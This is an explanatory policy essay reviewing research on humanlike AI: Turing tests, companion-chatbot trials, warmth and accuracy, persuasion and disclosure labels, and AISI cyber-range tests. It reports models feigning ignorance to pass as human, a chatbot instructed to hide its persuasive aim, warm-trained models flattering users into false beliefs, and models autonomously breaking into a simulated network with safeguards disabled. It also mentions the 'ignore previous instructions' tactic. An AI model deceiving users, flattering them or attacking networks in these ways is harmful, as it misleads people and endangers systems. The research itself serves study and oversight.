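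Judges rarely tried to find out how capable a witness was. In the three-party test, they made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences in half, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. As reasons for their verdicts, they most often cited writing style (27%) and how the conversation flowed (23%). *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) had reported a similar pattern in a controlled experiment with 500 people, where 43% of reasons concerned style and 10% concerned knowledge or reasoning.

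Some of these cues involve seeming less capable. In the three-party test, judges who picked a witness as human because it didn't know something were unusually likely to be right, so a capable model has to hide some of its knowledge to seem human. The 2023 game included three pairs of similar prompts that differed in how many spelling and grammar mistakes they called for. In each pair, the prompt that called for more mistakes had the higher pass rate (50% versus 35% in one pair), though bad spelling doesn't change how well a system can break into a network.

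A few tactics did expose the models. Typing nonsense and ordering the witness to ignore its previous instructions both worked well, but few judges tried either. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so better judges may have happened to use them.

### Do more capable models pass more often?

The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that ran from 1990 to 2020, never awarded its grand prize for passing the Turing test. *Who are you?* describes a later online game with more than 1.5 million players, in which people who chatted with a bot for two minutes recognized it 60% of the time. Three-party tests are harder for a machine. In these tests, judges identified older language models more than 90% of the time, but identified GPT-4.5 with a persona 27% of the time.

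These tests differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the model. The 2023 game allows a closer comparison, because Jones and Bergen gave four of the same prompts to both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 did better with all four. With the best prompt, GPT-4 passed in 50% of games and GPT-3.5 in 14%. Some samples were tiny, though, because the software gave more games to the systems that were winning. In the controlled 2024 experiment, GPT-4 passed 54% of the time and GPT-3.5 50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

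Still, the persona worked only because the language models could act it out. No instruction would get ELIZA to play a student who complains about her roommate and remembers the roommate's name ten messages later. Jones and Bergen also point out that spelling mistakes and slang can't fully explain a high score in the three-party game, where a model has to be more convincing than half of the real people it is compared with.

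A high win rate is therefore reasonable evidence that a system is good with language, but a low one shows almost nothing. If a high win rate triggered rules about general capability, those rules would miss every strong model whose developer had given it a plain manner. They would also cover models that are good at conversation but bad at anything dangerous.

A test with a newer model suggests that developers may not need to write the persona themselves. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (May 2026), Segersven and Henttonen ran a three-party game in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected it to fail, partly because everyday spoken Finnish differs so much from the written language that dominates training data. They described the experiment to the model and had it write its own prompt. The model's prompt called for short answers, small hesitations and occasional inconsistency. Bergen had said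 that the earlier models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out how to do it. The Finnish result suggests that a later model could work it out, although he and Jones hadn't asked GPT-4.5 to try.

In 36 games lasting between 30 and 100 minutes, the Finnish judges made 17 correct and 16 incorrect final choices, and three were too unsure to count. Colloquial language misled them most. They cited it as a sign of a human author in 23 judgments, of which two were correct and 15 were wrong. The sample is so small that the judges' true accuracy could be about two in three. The experiment also lacked a weak program like ELIZA to show that judges could spot an obvious machine, and the software told the model how long the human's answer was. The result casts doubt on whether language offers much protection, but it isn't precise enough to rank ChatGPT 5.2 against earlier models.

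Speech is harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges of spoken dialogues were right 73% of the time. Nine AI models given the same task averaged 45%, and the best reached 63%, so a regulator couldn't yet rely on software to do the judging.

All of these judges knew they might be dealing with a machine, which most people answering a message don't have in mind. Jones and Bergen therefore expect deception to be easier outside the laboratory. Judges can also do worse when they can't ask their own questions. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), new participants read transcripts of earlier games, as someone might read an argument between strangers online, and judged GPT-4 to be human more often than the actual humans. A Turing test also can't predict how attached people will become to a companion chatbot they know is software.

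### Does seeming human make a machine seem dangerous?

People can react to a machine's humanlike features without mistaking it for a human. In 2012 the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner showed people a robot either from the front, where it had a humanlike face, or from behind, where its wiring was visible. People who saw the face found the robot more unnerving and were more likely to think it could feel. In another experiment, people were given only a description of a computer, and they found one with feelings more unnerving than one that could act on its own.

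A humanlike body can make people fear harm as well as feel uneasy. Francesco Ferrari, Maria Paola Paladino and Jolanda Jetten (2016) showed people pictures of plainly mechanical robots, two-legged humanoids, and androids that looked almost exactly human. The androids raised the most concern about damage to humans and their identity, and the mechanical robots the least. The participants were judging from pictures, which don't show a robot's strength, software or purpose. Judging danger this way is close to the android fallacy that Richards and Smart had warned lawyers about.

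Other experiments vary what people believe a machine can do. Jakub Złotowski and colleagues found that people who believed robots were autonomous considered them more of a threat to human safety, jobs and identity, and were more willing to halt robotics research. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) reported four preregistered experiments in which a total of 2,702 people read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient (able to feel), both or neither. Sentience did more than autonomy to make people attribute a mind to the AI and care about how others treat it, while autonomy did more to make the AI seem threatening.

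That reaction makes more sense than the one to android faces, because a system that acts without supervision has more opportunities to do damage, whether or not it feels anything. But describing the AI as autonomous had no effect on which policies people supported, and describing it as sentient had inconsistent effects.

Humanlike wording alone seems to have even less effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), US participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films. One version of each text used humanlike language, such as saying that models "think", while the other made the same points by describing mechanisms. Before and after reading, the 815 people in the final sample answered questions about loss of control, responsibility for harm, safety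 testing and AI's effect on society. The wording made little or no difference to their answers.

A separate group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI and their views shifted substantially, so the method could detect a change of opinion. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that one reading session can't rule out a slow effect from years of headlines. They also found that this group then described a chatbot in more humanlike terms, so people may talk about AI as if it were human partly because they are already worried about it.

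### When seeming human makes a machine seem safe

With products that give advice, the effect is often the opposite. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people use versions of a financial adviser with more or less humanlike designs. People who found the adviser more human trusted its competence and goodwill more, and therefore saw less risk in following its recommendations. But among participants who knew a lot about finance, those who found it more human saw more risk.

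The researchers assigned the designs, but their analysis relies on how human each participant found the adviser. Someone inclined to trust software may also be more likely to find it human, so the link could be partly due to personality. Perceiving less risk also isn't necessarily a mistake if the advice is good. The study does suggest that the people reassured by a humanlike manner are those least able to check financial advice.

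Reani and colleagues review earlier experiments in which humanlike systems sometimes seemed riskier to people and sometimes less risky. In one, people who perceived a language model as more human thought its information was more accurate and worried less about the consequences of errors. In a study of banking assistants, perceived risk didn't rise or fall steadily as the assistant's appearance became more human. In a third, giving gambling machines humanlike features made people who felt powerless see more risk and people who felt powerful see less. *Beyond the Machine*, a paper on the theory of anthropomorphism in AI, also predicts that humanlike voices and faces will suggest both opportunities and threats.

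### Why lawmakers might turn to resemblance

Laws based on resemblance may exist because humanlike machines frighten voters, and frightened voters want regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for the second claim. It used a nationally representative US survey from 2023 and found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to favor slowing its development or banning advanced systems, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. The same survey program found 69% support for a ban on sentient AI and 63% for a ban on AI smarter than humans, so there is majority support for banning both kinds of resemblance.

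However, a survey can't show that making people afraid would change their views on policy, and the first half of the explanation holds better for androids than for chatbots. None of these experiments studied legislators. It seems at least as likely that lawmakers regulate AI by its resemblance to humans because they can see that resemblance. A senator can open an app and notice that it calls itself her friend, but she can't tell how many operations went into training it or whether it could help someone make a toxin. Lawmakers also respond to particular tragedies, and Governor Hochul had a real death in mind when she signed New York's law.

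If public alarm does influence these laws, it may not be strongest where humanlike design does the most damage. People can worry about a robot with a human face without knowing what it does. A friendly AI financial adviser with a human name can cost an inexperienced investor her savings, yet she may be less likely than anyone to ask for a law against it.

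## Trials that measure harm from humanlike design

Trusting a friendly adviser isn't harmful in itself, so since 2025 several teams have tested for harm by comparing more and less humanlike versions of a system. Some measured changes in users' loneliness, dependence or beliefs, while others asked both versions the same questions and counted the wrong answers. Most studied companionship, advice or persuasion, where seeming human could itself cause the harm. If humanlike design makes little difference there, it is unlikely to make much difference to the risk of computer intrusion.

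### Voice, text and hours of use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports one of the first long trials, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The trial followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

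An expressive voice is one of the most obvious humanlike features a designer can add. An early version of the paper reported differences between voice and text, but the revised analysis found no significant effect of voice, text or topic. With roughly 330 people in each group, the trial could have missed a small effect, though probably not a large one.

Participants who talked longer had worse outcomes. But the researchers randomly assigned only the design, and participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led them to talk longer. California's daily time limits for children are based on the assumption that the time spent talking causes some of the harm. To test that, researchers would also have to randomly assign how long participants talk.

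Studies of how users see a chatbot have the same weakness as Reani and colleagues' financial adviser study, because researchers can assign the chatbot but not how human each user finds it. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) describe anthropomorphism as mediating the social effects of companion chatbots, meaning that the effects depend on how human each user takes the chatbot to be.

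### Turning relationship-seeking up and down

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's whole manner. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues trained an additional list, called a steering vector, which makes the model's replies more relationship-seeking when added to those numbers and less so when subtracted. They set the dose by multiplying the vector by a number from −1 to +1. They made five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, with replies ranging in tone from cold and formal to warm and eager for company.

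The relationship-seeking versions joked, simulated emotion, claimed personal experiences, confided in the user and showed an interest in the user's life. Together, these behaviours cover nearly all of surface humanlikeness except a voice and a face. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

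The table compares people who had a relationship-seeking version with people who had a relationship-avoiding one. The first seven differences are in points on 100-point scales. The last two are in standard deviations, where 0.2 usually counts as small.

| Outcome after repeated use | Difference |
|---|---|
| Sees the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Feels understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sad when conversations end | +6.0 |
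| Intends to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Believes AI really is conscious | +4.9 |
| Relies on it | +2.7 |
| Finds it helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Emotional health | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Social health | +0.04 (not significant) |

The design therefore caused attachment, which is the evidence that defenders of rules about resemblance needed. In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, but their sadness at parting had grown. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. When such a version was combined with emotional conversations, there was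 about one more for every 11 people.

Yet a month of this had no measurable effect on people's health. The topic of conversation mattered slightly more than the chatbot's manner. People who discussed their feelings ended with marginally worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than people who debated UK politics. The participants were adults from the general population, and the researchers monitored their welfare, so the trial doesn't show how such a chatbot would affect a depressed 15-year-old. The researchers also asked everyone to chat for ten minutes a day, so the trial would not detect any harm that a relationship-seeking chatbot might do by keeping people up until three in the morning.

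Attachment peaked at a multiplier of about 0.5 and was lower at 1, where people seem to have found the chatbot excessive. A legal trigger that treats more humanlike systems as more hazardous would therefore rank systems at the top of this scale in the wrong order. If a regulator ordered the maker of a companion chatbot at 1 to tone it down, the maker could comply by moving it to 0.5, and its users would probably become more attached.

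General assistants are already close to that peak. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025 on relationship-seeking. Scores rose each year, and the median 2025 model scored about 0.28. A third of their participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general products such as ChatGPT. These findings favor the broader state definitions.

### Warm models and wrong answers

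A friendly manner might also do harm by making a system's answers worse. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had a model rewrite the replies to sound warmer while keeping their content. They trained five language models on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warmer versions the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

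The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Warm models were also more likely to agree with an unhappy user who believed the Earth was flat.

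Most of the usual checks would have missed this hazard. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The extra training used very little compute compared with the original training, so a compute threshold would not distinguish the two versions. A rule based on the system's manner has an advantage over capability tests and compute thresholds for this hazard, but not for deliberate misuse, because the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

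But any further training can damage a model, so the warmth might not have caused the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by training three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, used a different control. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same public source, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. Training on the original replies hurt the models about as much as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more. A Llama model lost 9 points on a test of common misconceptions with both sets of replies. On school mathematics, it lost 14 points with the original replies but gained 2 with the warm ones. Shi and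 colleagues mainly blame the mismatch between long training chats and short factual test questions.

The two results may be compatible. Shi and colleagues' Llama model has only 8 billion parameters, while the cold control used larger models, and small models may lose more of what they had learned when they are retrained. Shi and colleagues also trained versions to match their tone to the task: direct for mathematics, firm with false claims, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. These versions beat the uniformly warm ones in all six comparisons on a test of whether a model under pressure still states what it otherwise treats as true, though the test has only 125 questions.

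A regulatory trigger that covered every warm system would therefore include some that are kind to a grieving user but blunt about drug doses. As far as these experiments show, the harm comes from warmth when the user needs a correction.

Errors do more harm if users don't notice them, and the technology workers in Díaz and colleagues' focus groups thought humanlike answers made errors harder to notice. A content manager said a chatbot answers so much like a person that a careless reader will "just run with it". An engineer said a chatbot had suggested a command that would have badly damaged his system. Besides such miscalibrated trust, the groups raised five other hazards: extra work, believable fakes, worse social interaction, gaps in users' knowledge of AI, and job losses.

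The hazards people noticed depended heavily on their jobs. Of 35 remarks about abuse and fraud, 27 came from policy staff. One of these staff members had left a company partly because she couldn't keep up with AI-generated identity documents. She used "humanlike" to mean that the forgeries looked like official papers. A rule for chatbots that seem human would not cover a program that forges driving licences, because a forged licence has no personality. The discussions record what workers saw or feared, but don't measure how often it happened.

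### What makes a chatbot persuasive

A humanlike manner might seem most dangerous in persuasion, because human persuaders rely on rapport. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this with three unusually large experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In total, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers measured how far each person's opinion moved on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no conversation of this kind.

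Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and talking with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A conversation gives the model room for many more arguments, and the rest of the results suggest that these mattered more than the sense of talking to someone. So although conversation is part of what makes a system seem human, its advantage here may not support regulating AI by how humanlike it seems.

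Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight strategies. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Deep canvassing, in which human campaigners listen without judging and swap personal stories, did worse than the plain instruction, as did recasting arguments in the listener's moral terms. Giving the model personal information about the user added less than half a point on average.

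When instructed to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. Few human canvassers could make that many in nine minutes, so the model's advantage came from an ability that makes it less like a person. Many of the claims were wrong, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

A model's size only modestly predicted how persuasive it was. Tenfold more training compute was associated with 1.6 extra points, while two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because of later training. The researchers also built a scoring model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. A regulator concerned about persuasion would learn more from testing for it than from training records or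 how humanlike the chatbot seems.

### What happens when people know it is a machine

Walsh and Dennett feared that chatbots would persuade people who mistake them for fellow citizens. If that mistake is why a chatbot persuades people, labeling it as AI should weaken its influence. A chatbot that is just as persuasive with the label must be persuading people for some other reason, so a disclosure law would not reduce the danger.

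*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a test in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. The researchers told some of them that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average. The labels made no significant difference, even though 94.6% of those who saw one believed it.

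Other experiments have found a penalty for messages attributed to AI. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI, and another in which readers preferred vaccine messages that appeared to come from health authorities. The findings may differ partly because researchers measured different things, since people can rate a machine's argument as weak and still change their minds because of it.

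Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, ran the closest test of the European disclosure duty, in the week before it took effect. They had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign and was instructed to persuade with facts and hide that it was trying to persuade. One group saw no label. Another saw a card with an AI label before the chat and a banner throughout. The third group's card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose.

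| What people saw | Shift in opinion, 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label had no useful effect, and the statistical test ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. This is probably because at least 98% of each group already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Nearly 30% of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one.

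Revealing the instructions halved the effect. People argued back more in their own minds, found the conversation more manipulative and favored stronger penalties for the campaign. Because the card disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, the experiment can't show which mattered most. The card might also work less well after repeated viewings, and a dishonest campaign could lie about its instructions. Even so, the result supports a duty to disclose what a chatbot is trying to do, which applies just as well to a chatbot that writes in dry, impersonal prose.

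Labels may still help in ways this experiment couldn't detect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required everyone to exchange at least two rounds of messages, but a voter at home who sees the label can close the window. Neither experiment involved impersonation. If an AI pretends to be a jailed grandson and asks his grandmother for money, a truthful label would tell her that she is talking to an AI.

### Reminders during a relationship

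Some state laws require a chatbot to repeat that it is not human, and New York requires this at least every three hours. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a banner kept this reminder on the screen the whole time, but it changed how warmly people felt toward the chatbot by less than 5.2 points in either direction. This is evidence against reminders, though feelings about a campaign's chatbot after a few minutes are a poor guide to feelings about a companion chatbot after a year.

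The information may also fail to change how users respond. Like Weizenbaum's secretary, they may know that they are using a program and still respond as if it had a mind. Freire and colleagues compare this to seeing a face in a cloud.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo go further and argue that reminders may hurt lonely users. A man who talks to a chatbot because he has nobody else already knows it's a chatbot, and telling him again every three hours may mainly remind him that he has nobody else. A finding by Kirk and colleagues loosely fits this concern: among participants who chose to say goodbye to the AI at the end of the trial, 15.8% of those with the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Evidently a cold manner can upset people too. But that version was cold all month, so the finding doesn't show what a brief notice would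 do in an otherwise friendly conversation.

The best reply is that people's beliefs can change over time. After a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot, participants were more inclined to think that AI is conscious, while a single conversation had no such effect. A notice at sign-up can't correct a belief that forms weeks later. But these participants still knew they were talking to software. They had become more inclined to think that software can feel, and telling them "I am an AI" doesn't address that belief.

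A trial could settle much of this by assigning regular users of AI companions to receive no reminders, the standard notice, or a notice about the product's purpose, for example that the company earns more when they stay longer. The researchers would need to measure distress as well as attachment. They would also need to report results for the loneliest users separately, because if a notice helped most people slightly and hurt a few badly, the average could hide the harm.

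### Relationship-seeking, memory, flattery and voice

Among the features lawmakers have singled out, relationship-seeking has the strongest evidence against it, because Kirk and colleagues varied it at random and found that it led to attachment. But their steering vector changed many behaviors together, so the results don't show whether a legislature should ban jokes, claims of emotion or questions about the user's day, some of which may be harmless.

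The evidence against memory is much weaker. Kirk and colleagues let half the chatbots use earlier conversations, and people rated those chatbots' memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the others. People saw the chatbots with memory as slightly more of a friend (3 points), but memory had no detectable effect on their health and little on most other outcomes. People also rated relationship-seeking chatbots without memory 13 points more personalized than cold ones. New York's limits on memory may therefore keep a chatbot from warning a child about her peanut allergy without making her much less attached to it. However, a month of short chats may be too little to show the effects of years of shared history.

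Flattery is easier to test than either. An examiner can state something false, or express an opinion, and count how often the model agrees. In Shi and colleagues' version of this test, their three models resisted agreeing with the user only 4% to 6% of the time before any warmth training, so warmth could hardly make them worse. Training one of them to be firm with users who were wrong raised its resistance rate only from 3.7% to 9.6%.

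Voice has the least support as a predictor of harm, since Fang and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on loneliness or dependence. They did not study telephone fraud, where voice could matter a great deal.

Relationship-seeking and flattery are therefore better grounds for a rule than humanlikeness as a whole, and for political persuasion the chatbot's instructions matter more than either. An overall humanlikeness score could even be lower for a more harmful chatbot. Some of Jones and Bergen's judges took rudeness as a sign of a person, so a companion that praises everything its user says and never pretends to be human might do badly on a Turing test and still make its user dependent on it.

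## What tests of dangerous capabilities find

A trial of a companion chatbot needs human participants, because any harm would be to the people who use it. Testers can find out whether a model can break into a company's network by building a practice network and letting the model try. The result depends on choices the testers make beforehand, such as which harm to test for and what to compare the model with.

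### From a feared harm to a safeguard

Testers start from a specific harm, such as a novice making a biological weapon, and ask experts where the attempt would fail today. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, calls this point a bottleneck. A novice can read about laboratory work but may lack the hands-on skill to do it. If so, the dangerous ability is guiding a novice through practical work, so the testers build a task that requires that ability.

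A score on this task means little without a comparison. In a made-up trial, 100 novices attempt a harmless laboratory exercise with the model's help and 25 succeed, while 10 of another 100 succeed with only the internet. The relevant figure for safety is the 15-percentage-point increase in the success rate. With 20 novices in each group, the same rates would give five successes against two, a gap that could easily arise by chance.

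Trials like this are slow, so developers usually begin with quicker tests. They may compare the new model with an older one they already consider safe to release, and stop there if the new model does consistently worse on biology questions. If it does better, they test for particular bottlenecks, and if it passes those tests too, they may simulate most of an attack from start to finish. Comparing the two models first saves a lot of work, but it relies on the developer having judged the older model correctly.

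The developer should set the threshold before anyone sees the results, because a company with a finished product has a strong incentive to find its scores acceptable. The developer also decides in advance what it will do if the model crosses the threshold, such as adding filters that block dangerous requests, protecting the model better against theft, or limiting access to customers it has checked. These measures reduce the risk but leave the hazard in place, because the model is still as capable as before. Testers therefore often switch the filters off to see what the model can do.

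### Thresholds in company frameworks and the EU code

Several large developers publish frameworks that rate models by their dangerous capabilities. OpenAI gives a model its highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical", if the model can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

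In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached this level, so it expanded testing of its safeguards before it had a firm answer. Anthropic had acted on similar doubts in May 2025, when it put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. Acting on "cannot rule out" means accepting more false alarms to get fewer misses. This is sensible when a successful attack would do much more harm than the extra safeguards, but the safeguards still cost money. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs.

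On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. OpenAI still released it, with stronger safeguards. Under the ban proposed by Sanders and Casar, a similar finding about hacking could have made the model illegal.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories, not the code, define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, and specify the safeguards for each. This keeps the code flexible, but two companies could set different tiers for the same danger.

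Harmful manipulation is the one risk on the European list where a humanlike manner might matter directly. Even for this risk, the code requires developers to assess whether a model can manipulate people, not how humanlike it seems. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments support that choice, because the most persuasive models changed minds mainly by making many factual claims.

### Comparing AI with people one ability at a time

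Many thresholds in these frameworks refer to human beings. The table lists some from the companies' 2025 versions.

| Developer | Ability | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Help with biological or chemical weapons | Can novices do more with the model than with the tools available in 2021? |
| Anthropic | Help with such weapons | Does the model significantly help people with only a basic technical background? |
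| Anthropic | AI research | Can the model do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company? |
| Google DeepMind | AI research | Can the model replace a team of the company's own researchers at a similar cost? |

These capability tests do compare AI with people, but each one compares a single ability that leads to a particular harm. A test of network intrusion would immediately detect the hypothetical AI system specialized in intrusion that most measures of general ability missed.

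A test's results also depend on who takes part. Helping novices reach the level of a trained biologist would greatly increase the number of people who could attempt an attack. Helping leading experts design something entirely new would enable far fewer people, but each might do more damage. A model could do one without the other, so a test with only novices would miss a model that greatly helps specialists but not beginners.

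Tests also use human performance to measure how difficult a task is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates how long a task would take a human expert, then finds the longest tasks that a model can reliably complete on its own. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that this length was doubling every 4.7 months at 80% reliability. In November 2025, it had estimated eight months.

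A model can work much faster than a person. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished a task that could take a human security expert about 12 hours in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. A yes-or-no test of whether the model "matches" the expert would not show this roughly seventyfold difference in speed. Defenders who count on an attack taking days would need to know about it.

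### The Zero Energy test

Cyber tests used to be mostly self-contained puzzles in which the solver looks for a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these puzzles are unrealistic, are too simple for advanced models, and don't represent well how defenders monitor a network. AISI therefore began building "cyber ranges", which are whole simulated networks.

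AISI's hardest cyber range so far, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The designers planted a weak route for the model to find in earlier ranges, but they planted none in this one. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for three OpenAI models, which had to break into the network without human help.

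| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row, but it may not always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 80% would do the same about 7% of the time. The difference hardly matters to an attacker, who could try again for another $168. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

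AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and had expected it to stay difficult for much longer. Some news coverage compared those five months with the five-hour run, but the five months were spent making the test, and nobody reported how long human intruders would have needed to pass it.

Progress since the spring is easier to judge. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network with a built-in attack route. AISI reports that the model finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. The two Astra models beat a much harder range in every completed run, partly by doing original research, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools.

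The test conditions favored the models in several ways. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the testers disabled the safeguards against cyber misuse, so the results don't reflect what the public versions will do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the range had automatic security controls but no security team watching for intruders and responding. It also reports that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold.

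Other conditions may have made the task harder. The models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most companies', which gave them fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI plans to test the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it, which should show how much the error helped.

The result therefore shows a hazard, but the risk to real companies remains uncertain. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on cybersecurity help, and offers a less restricted version only to approved security users. But developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make them work, so anyone who downloads one can try to remove its safeguards. AISI found that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Nobody knows whether open models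 will match the Astra models' jump as quickly. If they do, people outside the laboratory will be able to use similarly capable models with the safeguards switched off, as they were in the test.

Without waiting for a test with live defenders, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of these models changes the risk calculation for every organization.

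### Whether seeming human had anything to do with it

AISI counted successful runs and recorded their time and cost. It isn't obvious how a first name or a friendlier tone could change these figures, and no judge had to decide whether the model seemed like a person. All three models come from the same company and can hold a fluent conversation, so most definitions in the companion chatbot laws would treat them alike. But one model never broke in, while the other two broke in on every completed run.

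But the range also had no real users for a model to deceive, and human intruders often get in by tricking an employee. Seeming human is itself a dangerous ability in that part of an attack, as it is in other impersonation. AISI has separately developed a way to measure how much text-based models can help with fraud and cybercrime.

General ability is arguably a better warning sign. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking skill increasingly arises as a by-product of general improvements, such as better programming and longer independent work. A rule based on general ability would probably have singled out the Astra models too, but it would not have shown whether they could break into anything. It would also treat a model that had lost its hacking skill through careful training the same as one that had kept it.

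Even within hacking, one score isn't enough to judge how dangerous a model is. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI, used challenges based on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest category, "Elite", even though GPT-6 Astra beat AISI's hardest network every time.

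### Biological and chemical tools without conversation

Some of the AI systems that most worry biosecurity researchers cannot chat. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, describe AI-enabled biological tools as "narrow but highly capable" systems trained on biological data. Scientists use them, for example, to design proteins or predict how a virus will mutate, which helps them develop medicines and vaccines. The policy research institute RAND warns in its *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* that malicious users could use the same tools to make pathogens that evade immunity.

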